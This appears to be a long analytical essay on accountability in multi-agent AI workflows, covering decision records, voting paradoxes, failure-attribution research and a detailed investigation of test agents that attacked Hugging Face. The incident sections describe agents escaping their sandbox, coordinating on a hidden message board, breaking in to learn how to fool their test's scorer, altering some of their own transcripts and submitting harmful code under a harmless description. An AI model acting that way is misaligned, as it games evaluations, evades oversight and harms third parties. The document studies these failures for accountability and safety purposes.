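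Each commercial arrangement had only 12 runs, so the pipeline's 83 per cent reflects two failures. The models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were easy enough for one commercial model to do alone. Liu also wrote the rules that set the penalty for a handoff in the simulation, and presents the work as a way to develop a theory, not as an estimate of how agentic systems perform in general. Neither study measured whether a person could explain the result. Even so, the real runs suggest that a single agent is probably the efficient choice for a small task that one strong model can do. Using one agent also avoids handoffs, where a reason could be lost.

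### A workflow without a decision point

Four agents contributed to the decision to pay the foundry in advance. A terms agent obtained two prices, £64,000 on delivery or £60,000 in advance. A budget agent with a limit of £62,000 rejected the higher one. The finance agent confirmed that the foundry was sound, and the orchestrator combined the results and placed the order. Each step had a sensible reason, but no agent compared the saving of £4,000 with a one in ten chance of losing £60,000, which is an average loss of £6,000. If the foundry fails and the board asks why the company took that risk, the trace will not contain a reason.

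Records of automated decisions are usually designed for a bounded event, in which data goes in, a model or a set of rules processes it, and a result comes out. When an orchestrator delegates the work, the decision is a network of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs and reasoning. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this decision diffusion. A log entry can describe any one of the smaller decisions without describing the decision that matters to the board.

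Solozobov's schema for recording decisions has six groups of properties. Solozobov rated how well different kinds of system fill it without extra logging or tools. Systems of fixed rules and systems of several agents were at opposite extremes.

| What the schema records | Fixed rules | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the information available | Filled | Partly, scattered among the agents |
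| Logic: how the information led to the result | Filled | Hidden inside models whose output varies |
| Boundary: the threshold between one result and another | Filled | Missing, because it emerges over many steps |
| Quality: signs of how reliable the decision was | Filled | Hidden, with no defined way to combine agents' signals |
| Override: who could step in, and whether they did | Filled | Missing, because the chain sets no limits of authority |
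| Time: the order of events, with proof that the record is intact | Partly | Partly, because agents do not coordinate their timestamps |

Fixed rules fill five of the six groups. Systems that combine a statistical model with rules fill three, a statistical model with a human reviewer fills one, and agentic systems fill none.

In the foundry's case, anyone can find the £62,000 budget limit in the trace. But the company never set a limit on how much risk it would accept in return for a discount, and the agents took that risk without a recorded limit. The log records that the orchestrator sent the money, but not what authority it had to take the risk. Solozobov argues that accountability needs evidence of why an action was authorised as well as evidence that it happened.

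The score of zero should be read with caution, because the ratings are Solozobov's own judgements and the paper leaves empirical validation to later work. The ratings also concern workflows in which agents choose how to delegate. An insurer whose workflow always ends in the same fixed rule does have a final decision point, though the rule can only combine the results that reach it. Solozobov expects that linked records of every delegation would partly fill four of the six groups, provided that outside suppliers of agents cooperate. The logic and the boundary would remain unavailable for agents that run on large general-purpose models.

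### When majorities contradict each other

A designer might try to restore a clear decision point by having several agents judge the same case and counting their votes. But the resulting decision can contradict its own grounds. Suppose an insurer pays a claim if and only if the policy covers the loss and the documents are genuine. Three agents check the file and answer both questions.

| | Does the policy cover the loss? | Are the documents genuine? | Pay? |
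|---|---|---|---|
| Checker one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker two | Yes | No | No |
| Checker three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No checker has made a logical mistake. Checker one accepts that the policy covers the loss and that the documents are genuine, so it would pay. Checker two doubts the documents and checker three doubts the cover, so each would refuse. The checkers accept each condition by two votes to one, but the insurer refuses to pay by the same margin.

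An employee now has to write the refusal letter. She cannot write that the policy excludes the loss or that the documents are false, because a majority of the checkers found that the policy covers the loss and a majority found the documents genuine. A truthful letter would explain that two checkers refused, each for a reason that the other two checkers rejected. The customer could rebut either reason by quoting the insurer's own record.

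Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. It need not be rare. If each checker independently answers yes to each question with probability p, the pattern appears with probability 6p⁴(1 − p)², because there are six ways to pick one checker who rejects the cover and a different one who rejects the documents. At p = 0.9, that is about 3.9 per cent of claims. Checkers that run on the same model will tend to agree more often, which makes the pattern rarer but the vote less useful. Liu calls this pseudo-diversity, in which several agents seem to deliberate but add no independent judgement.

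A cleverer way of counting does not remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit considered procedures that turn individuals' judgements on connected questions into the judgements of a group. They set three requirements: the procedure must work for every combination of views that individuals could consistently hold, give every individual the same weight, and use the same rule to decide the group's view of each proposition, based only on what the individuals think of that proposition. They proved that no procedure can meet all three requirements and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views.

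The example of the three checkers shows why. Two accept that the policy covers the loss, two that the documents are genuine, and two that the insurer should refuse to pay. Because each statement has two supporters, a procedure that gives the checkers equal weight and treats the statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the insurer's rule, which requires payment when both conditions hold. Rejecting them also breaks the rule, because the insurer would then pay for a loss that the policy does not cover, on the basis of false documents.

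A common fix is to have the checkers vote only on the two conditions and have the software derive the payment decision from the results. Both conditions pass here, so the insurer pays and has a reason that fits its decision, but two of its three checkers would have refused the claim.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which mistakes are worse. Suppose each checker is right about each condition 80 per cent of the time, independently. Voting on the conditions then pays about 80 per cent of valid claims, compared with about 70 per cent for voting directly on payment. When exactly one condition fails, voting on the conditions wrongly pays about 9 per cent of claims, and the direct vote about 7 per cent. Voting on the conditions therefore gives the insurer a coherent reason and pays more valid claims, but it also pays somewhat more invalid ones. The insurer must also fix the list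 of conditions beforehand, and a different list could change the outcome.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

An engineer may be able to repair a workflow without a collective reason, as long as she knows which agent went wrong and where. Researchers call the search for this information failure attribution, and their results give some idea of how much an engineer can learn from a trace.

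*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy that names 14 types of failure and groups them under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The manufacturer could use it to count how often its agents withhold information from one another. However, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST labels a run as a whole, so it does not locate the step that failed.

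Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied that harder problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their dataset, Who&When, holds 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and they took the earliest when a run contained several. Three experts took 84 hours to label the failures, about 27 minutes for each, and were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their first answers.

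Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when shown the whole log at once (53.5 per cent of cases), and the right step most often when shown the log one step at a time (14.2 per cent). Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would have found the agent about 21 per cent of the time and the step about 12 per cent, so the model barely beat chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

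Later work has improved on these results, partly by using more complete logs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of the cases in Who&When cannot be settled reliably because it records what the agents wrote but not what they received. They collected 220 failures with complete traces, and a model that could search those traces identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. The figure for the step fell to about 17 per cent when the model lacked the agents' inputs and the description of the system, and rose to 33.3 per cent when parts of the workflow were rerun. These tests gave the model the correct answer to the original task, which an organisation investigating a complaint may not have. Without that answer, the 30.3 per cent fell to 26.1 per cent.

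Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report a further gain in *ASCon*. They trained a small model to estimate how likely each agent and each step is to be at fault, and gave its estimates to a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the Who&When dataset, this raised accuracy from 58.7 to 67.4 per cent in identifying the agent at fault and from 22.3 to 43.5 per cent in identifying the step. On another dataset, the small model alone reached 81.0 and 63.3 per cent, but they had trained it on examples from that dataset, whose labels were generated automatically.

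Identifying the step that caused a failure remains harder than identifying the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) claims the best step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compares, but all of them are much less accurate on steps than on agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with model size. Even at 43.5 per cent step accuracy, a manager who relied on the software to explain one customer's case would be more likely to blame the wrong step than the right one.

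The low scores may partly reflect the assumption that each failure has one cause. For 289 runs, In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they thought had caused the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent had a mark from just one expert. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames a different step from an analyst who is happy for them to start by writing code. On the longer runs, the best model's ranking of the steps scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking and a random order scored 0.13. The paper's conclusion that language models perform well once a test allows for several answers therefore seems too generous.

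Some of the experts' disagreement also comes from the lack of a shared rule. Chen and colleagues used a precise one, under which a checker takes the blame if it misses an error it was there to catch. Their annotators' first answers agreed fairly well, at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation could adopt a rule like that, but it would then be deciding whom to blame by convention. In the example of the three checkers, if the claim was in fact valid, correcting either checker two or checker three would have reversed the refusal. Both errors are decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and checker two takes the blame by convention, only because it answered first.

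The dataset Who&When Pro contains failures that were caused deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result. The inserted error is therefore certainly a cause, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures still have more than one acceptable answer.

### Traces and human meetings

Agents arguably make coordination more visible than people ever have. The minutes of a meeting rarely record who persuaded whom, and nobody can hold the meeting again with one remark removed. Liu points out that traces give researchers detail they seldom get from human organisations. The manufacturer could find the exact message in which "probably sound" became "financially sound", whereas in a human office the same change might have happened in an unrecorded conversation.

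Software can also simulate what would have happened otherwise. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had a language model query a driving simulator about how the traffic would have moved if one car had turned, or had not been there. The model used the results to explain what a car did, and another language model rated these explanations as more correct than those from the baseline methods.

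The case holds for the movement of information if the log keeps what each agent received as well as what it wrote. It also holds for votes, since software can store every checker's answers, while a committee might announce only the result. None of the attribution studies compares agents with people, so their low scores do not show that an inquiry into a human committee would be better at finding the decisive step.

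The case is weaker when applied to reasons. The board can ask a finance manager why she thought a £4,000 discount was worth the risk. She may admit that she never weighed the discount against the risk, do so then, and change the company's policy. The board can ask the finance agent the same question, but the reply will be new text about a comparison the agent never made. The manager's memory may be faulty and her account self-serving, but the board can press her on it and hold her to what she says.

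## What it takes to reconstruct the reasons afterwards

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had written out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI still had the messages they sent one another. Even so, OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. Outside investigators needed three visits to reach an account of the attack that they still call preliminary. American regulators had a similar difficulty in 2010, when they took nearly five months to explain a stock market crash that lasted about half an hour.

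### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network traffic, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, but OpenAI does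 not give their reasons in the report.

The agents' traffic put the server out of action on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it, so OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. The responders to the June alert had known about the board for more than a week and could have told these leaders what the agents were doing.

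A new message board appeared on 8 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents only on 20 July, when, after another internal alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.

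Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that began in July. But the repairs dealt with how the agents had got out and did not address why so many of them were trying to. Anyone who had investigated why might have discovered that many of the test's tasks were probably impossible.

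### Six days with the record

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

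On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's run with its full chain of thought. It later added some 200 more, and late on the last day it gave them the full message board. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of those 15 in the transcripts they had. The investigators had already written two drafts by the time OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

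For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the board, and the collection grew to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages and this time traced 99 to an agent in the collection. They could now read a message alongside the reasoning of the agent that wrote it and the agents that replied.

The agents' board held over 70,000 messages and files. Many messages were strings of capital letters and abbreviations that the agents understood at once but the investigators couldn't understand without context. One recurring word was "PHASEONE", which the investigators took for a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of one of the main organisers. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task, and a second agent with the same task had adopted a version of the name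 and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at an average of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, about 36 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote it up, while the investigators read selected passages and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

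### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was marked. Many had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted route. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. But they inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this scorer.

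As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI never ran the scoring check that the agents feared, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers they already had. The agents' reasoning may be an accurate record of why they acted, but a reader who had only the transcripts could not have learned that the whole effort was unnecessary. Only someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could have told them.

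The evidence on motive is weaker than the conclusion may suggest. The investigators had their AI agents label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one label. The AI readers labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. They also labelled 25 as having been assigned the work by another agent and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect these labels carefully, and they note that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

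The investigators also could not rerun the main model, as a faithfulness experiment would require, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This model, an internal research system, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Shutting it down was a sensible way to contain it, but the investigators then had only the record of what the agents had written and done. Some of that record was unreliable because the agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small alterations but cannot rule out subtler ones.

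The terms of the work also limited the investigation. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge that while drafting they had in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They cannot explain some of the events. At about 01:30 on 12 July, for example, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. They say they are less confident about the incident as a whole than about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

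### Two reports on the same events

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ in what they explain.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| What it explains best | The course of the break-in, the earlier alerts and the influence of training | How the agents organised themselves and why they joined |
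| Motive for the attack | Mainly to find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Altered records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | The agents altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts in places |
| What it leaves out | The exact instructions and most of the agents' own words | Training, security failures and OpenAI's response |

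The timing of events supports the independent account of the motive. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the agents could already generate the answer to any task when they attacked. They therefore had little need to steal answers, although a worked solution might still have helped make an answer look legitimate. OpenAI does mention that its models tried to deceive the automated grader, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. The difference still matters for the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would remove the motive that OpenAI stresses but would do little about agents that wanted to deceive whatever marked their work.

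The conflict over altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI may have meant copies of the logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report makes this clear. An outsider who read only OpenAI's report would have less reason to doubt the record.

OpenAI's report is the better source on the causes that came before July. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training and found that cheating had increased as training went on, partly because training had rewarded it. In one case, an agent whose task was to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where OpenAI stored the original, copied it and received full credit. These facts are probably a better explanation of why the agents attacked instead of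 giving up than anything in the agents' own reasoning.

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe them only in general terms, saying that the agents were to use the specified flaw and would fail if they took another approach. The public can therefore read a long account of the agents' reasons, but not the exact instructions the agents were responding to.

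### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators had trouble explaining how interacting programs behaved long before those programs could write. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent, and it recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), investigated the crash, which had lasted about half an hour. They published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September, 147 days later.

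Records of the trades were spread across many places. The futures exchange could identify the account behind each trade, but shares traded on several exchanges and other venues, which kept their own records in their own formats. The data that the SEC could request from brokers identified customers but left out the time of each trade, a serious gap when prices were changing by the second. The staff had to collect, convert and combine these records before they could explain anything. They also interviewed trading firms about why they had stopped buying, because the records didn't include their reasons.

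The regulators' explanation began with a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company chose a program that aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Nobody had chosen how fast the 9 per cent rule would sell in a falling market.

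CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, quickly disputed this account. It argued that the sales made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran, and that more than half of them took place while prices were recovering. In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to this form of manipulation, known as spoofing. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, although the exchange's records contained his orders. Economists still disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash.

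The SEC responded to the problem of scattered records with the Consolidated Audit Trail, which it proposed within weeks of the crash and adopted as a rule in 2012. Exchanges and brokers must report every order's origin, any change or cancellation, and its execution to one central database by the next morning. They must synchronise their clocks and use codes that link an order to a customer. Brokers sent their first reports in 2020, ten years after the crash.

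A database like this should spare investigators months of collecting and matching. But it covers shares and options, not futures, where the regulators thought the crash began. It also could not have settled the argument over causes, because no record of actual orders can show what other traders would have done without the fund's sale or Sarao's orders, or whether prices would still have collapsed. The Hugging Face investigators were in some ways better off, because their record included a stated reason for almost everything, but they could not read it all.

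### AI systems as readers of the record

Another AI system may be able to read a record that people cannot. Wijk and colleagues think they could not have attempted a similar investigation in the time they had without AI assistance. An AI reader can also put the same question to every transcript, which a human team would struggle to do. The investigators ran twelve such searches over the full collection. One of them led the investigators to discover that the agents had altered some records, which an earlier search of a smaller collection had missed.

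Hugging Face had used the same method while it was still responding to the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces its account of recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. It had to run the models itself. According to Elastic, a security software company, the leading commercial models refused the material because their safety filters mistook it for an attack. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem until OpenAI turned the filters off for them. A firm that plans to rely on an AI model to read evidence should check beforehand that the model will accept it.

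AI readers might also catch trouble as it happens. OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for. And in June, the first alert reached people who identified the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

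Somebody has to check the work of the AI agents that read the record. The investigators could not read the original record themselves, and they could not read all of their agents' analysis either. It ran to well over a thousand pages, and much of it was hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

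Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the episode, it replied that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

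One remedy is a second reader built on a different model, preferably from a different company. If each reader misses 20 per cent of the important events and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. A second reader built on the same model would add little, a problem Liu calls pseudo-diversity. Different companies' models may also miss the same events, because they are trained on similar text. Where two readers disagree, people still learn where to look.

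Readers can also be required to quote the entries behind each claim, as in the tool by Vineis and colleagues that ties its findings to entries in a trace. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, and a person can read it in context. This would expose invented facts but not omissions, and an exact quotation from an altered entry would still be false. The investigators also found that extracts from the agents' reasoning were hard to interpret without much of the surrounding text, so checking even one quotation could be slow.

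People can also check a random sample, which should come from the record itself because a sample of the passages the reader has selected cannot reveal what it overlooked. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and learned from them how incomplete their transcripts were. Samples are good for measuring common errors but poor for finding rare events. If a person checks 100 random classifications and finds no mistake, the true error rate is probably below about 3 per cent. But if five of the 1,300 transcripts contained the decisive evidence, a random 30 would include at least one of them only about 11 per cent of the time.

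A mistake like the one over "PHASEONE" could pass all these checks. Two models might both read the word as a stage of a project, every quotation containing it would be genuine, and a person who sampled the messages would probably read it the same way. To correct the mistake, the investigators needed a more complete record and enough time to go back to a word they thought they had understood.

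## Why people may not understand a record they can read

The Hugging Face investigators could read the word "PHASEONE" but thought it was a stage in a project, when it was an agent's name. Similarly, a supervisor at the insurer might read all sixty entries in the trace of Ruth Hallam's claim and understand every word, but not notice that nobody had asked how quickly the joint gave way. To notice that, she would need knowledge that the trace does not contain, and enough time to use it.

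### What documents leave out

Programmers had this problem long before AI agents. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build as they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. When a reason is socially absent, nobody has a theory of it in this sense.

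Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and a contract that let them ask the original group for advice. In several major cases, they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, because they had not seen that the compiler already had facilities for what they wanted. The documentation discussed those facilities at length. The original group spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless, although it was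 still visible.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part of it relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. Reading the program's documents does not enable someone to do these things. All three depend on recognising that one situation resembles another, and Naur thought people could not write down the criteria for that, just as they cannot write down the criteria for recognising a face.

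Insurance claims handlers can have similar knowledge. An experienced handler might know that insurers exclude slow leaks partly because a householder has time to notice and stop them. She would see that a joint that fails overnight is more like a pipe that bursts in a frost than a dripping tap, even if the invoice mentions corrosion. The contract does not state this reasoning, and adding a paragraph on corroded joints would not help with the next unusual case.

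Naur concludes that nobody can re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone. He bases this on two cases that he knew directly or from people involved, which is too little evidence for such a strong conclusion. He also writes that an attempt would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original, which implies that readers can build some theory from documents. A different theory may be good enough for an engineer who only has to make the program work. But Hallam wants to know why the insurer refused her claim, and a reader who builds a new rationale from the file would give her a defence composed after the decision.

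Naur's programmers could ask people who had the theory. When agents write the software for a workflow, or decide at each run how to divide the task, nobody may ever have had one. Naur calls a program dead when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still produces useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By that definition, an agentic workflow could be dead from the start, even if it settles most claims correctly.

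### Understanding as shared work

Naur held that a newcomer acquires the theory by working closely with people who already have it. The organisational theorist Karl Weick gave the social part of understanding an even larger role. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, summarise his view that people in organisations make sense of events together, through conversation, stories and action, and that they often act first and work out the meaning afterwards. On this view, a trace is only material that people can use to make sense of a decision. When claims handlers argue over an odd refusal, they are partly working out what it means, and they may never have that discussion if agents settle the claim.

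Guan and Rieh add that an AI summary changes what its reader has to do. A person reviewing a body of research has to compare definitions, group the papers and revise the groups as new evidence turns up, while someone given a finished synthesis mostly has to judge whether it sounds plausible. They do not test this claim in their position paper, but the two tasks do differ.

Records often leave out some of what people need to understand them. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) draws on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors read long, tangled discussions. The editors followed the arguments, but they also used what they knew about the participants and about how the community applies its rules in practice. Cho and colleagues compare this with a project team whose members know that a certain argument comes from an important stakeholder and that the team usually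 defers to him. A new member who read a summary of the arguments would not learn this until a senior colleague told her.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, looked for such gaps by following four members of a scientific team that kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a store that both people and agents could read. The team sometimes met with an agent that asked structured questions about a planned analysis, one at a time. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question. They settled such differences by talking, but much of what they said never entered the record. When members later passed agent-written code to one another, it often showed what the team had done but not why.

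People in a machine-learning team of seven believed they were pursuing the same objective, but their ideas of it differed slightly, and they often found this out only at the next meeting. They reported that agents increased the volume of work and widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. The researchers had the same problem with their own shared store. It held 186 meeting transcripts, but the written goals that their agents consulted first often no longer matched the team's current thinking.

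Lindley and colleagues cannot show that agents caused these problems, because they had no comparison with teams that worked without agents. Members of a team that meets once a week will come to understand the work differently between meetings, with or without agents. The small cases do show that team members can have full access to the same record, and good reason to use it, and still misunderstand what it means for the work.

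### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, describes a similar loss as a debt. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that messy, hurried code causes later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system over time. In severe cases, according to her later paper *Cognitive Tours* (2026), nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do.

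Storey's main example is a student team that was building a product with AI help. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of it. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They had not written down their reasons either, which Storey calls intent debt.

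An agentic workflow with a complete trace is more likely to have reasons that are recorded but not understood than the reverse. Storey (2026) describes this problem in a blog post from June. A project may have carefully recorded its goals, decisions and reasons, while its members still do not understand it because the records are scattered, lack context or are hard to navigate. She compares them to drivers at an unfamiliar junction with too many signs. AI tools have made it easy to produce more records, but people learn how a project works mainly by working on it.

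Storey accepts that programmers have always worked with code they only partly understood, but she argues that AI makes their understanding fall behind faster. People who write code themselves, even bad code, have to form some idea of how it works, but they can accept generated code without one. She also warns against using AI to write the explanations, because a team may mistake having those documents for understanding the code. An insurer that has one model summarise another model's trace runs the same risk.

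Her argument rests on experience and earlier research, since nobody has a good measure of cognitive debt. Developers report something like it, though. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge. However, 78.1 per cent used AI to explain code to them, and 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they developed their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. One interviewee had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology, and could check how the program behaved but not its code. An insurer is in much the same position if it checks only whether refusals look reasonable.

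### The arithmetic of attention

Even a reader with the right background has limited time. Suppose an insurer's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends three minutes on each. Reviewing one day's decisions would take 500 hours, so the insurer would need 63 people working eight hours a day, with no breaks or other duties, to keep up. Three minutes would give a reviewer three seconds for each entry in a trace as long as Hallam's.

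In general:

readers needed = decisions per day × share read × minutes per decision ÷ 480

Three minutes may be far too few, since the experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes per run. The table shows how many full-time readers would be needed for 10,000 decisions a day at each speed.

| Share of decisions read | 3 minutes each | 27 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
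| All | 63 | 563 |
| One in ten | 6 | 56 |
| One in a hundred | 0.6 | 6 |

An insurer could afford six people to study one decision in a hundred. They would learn a good deal about the workflow's common faults, but they would have a 99 per cent chance of missing Hallam's claim. Reading only the cases that customers complain about is cheaper, but it misses people who accept a wrong refusal.

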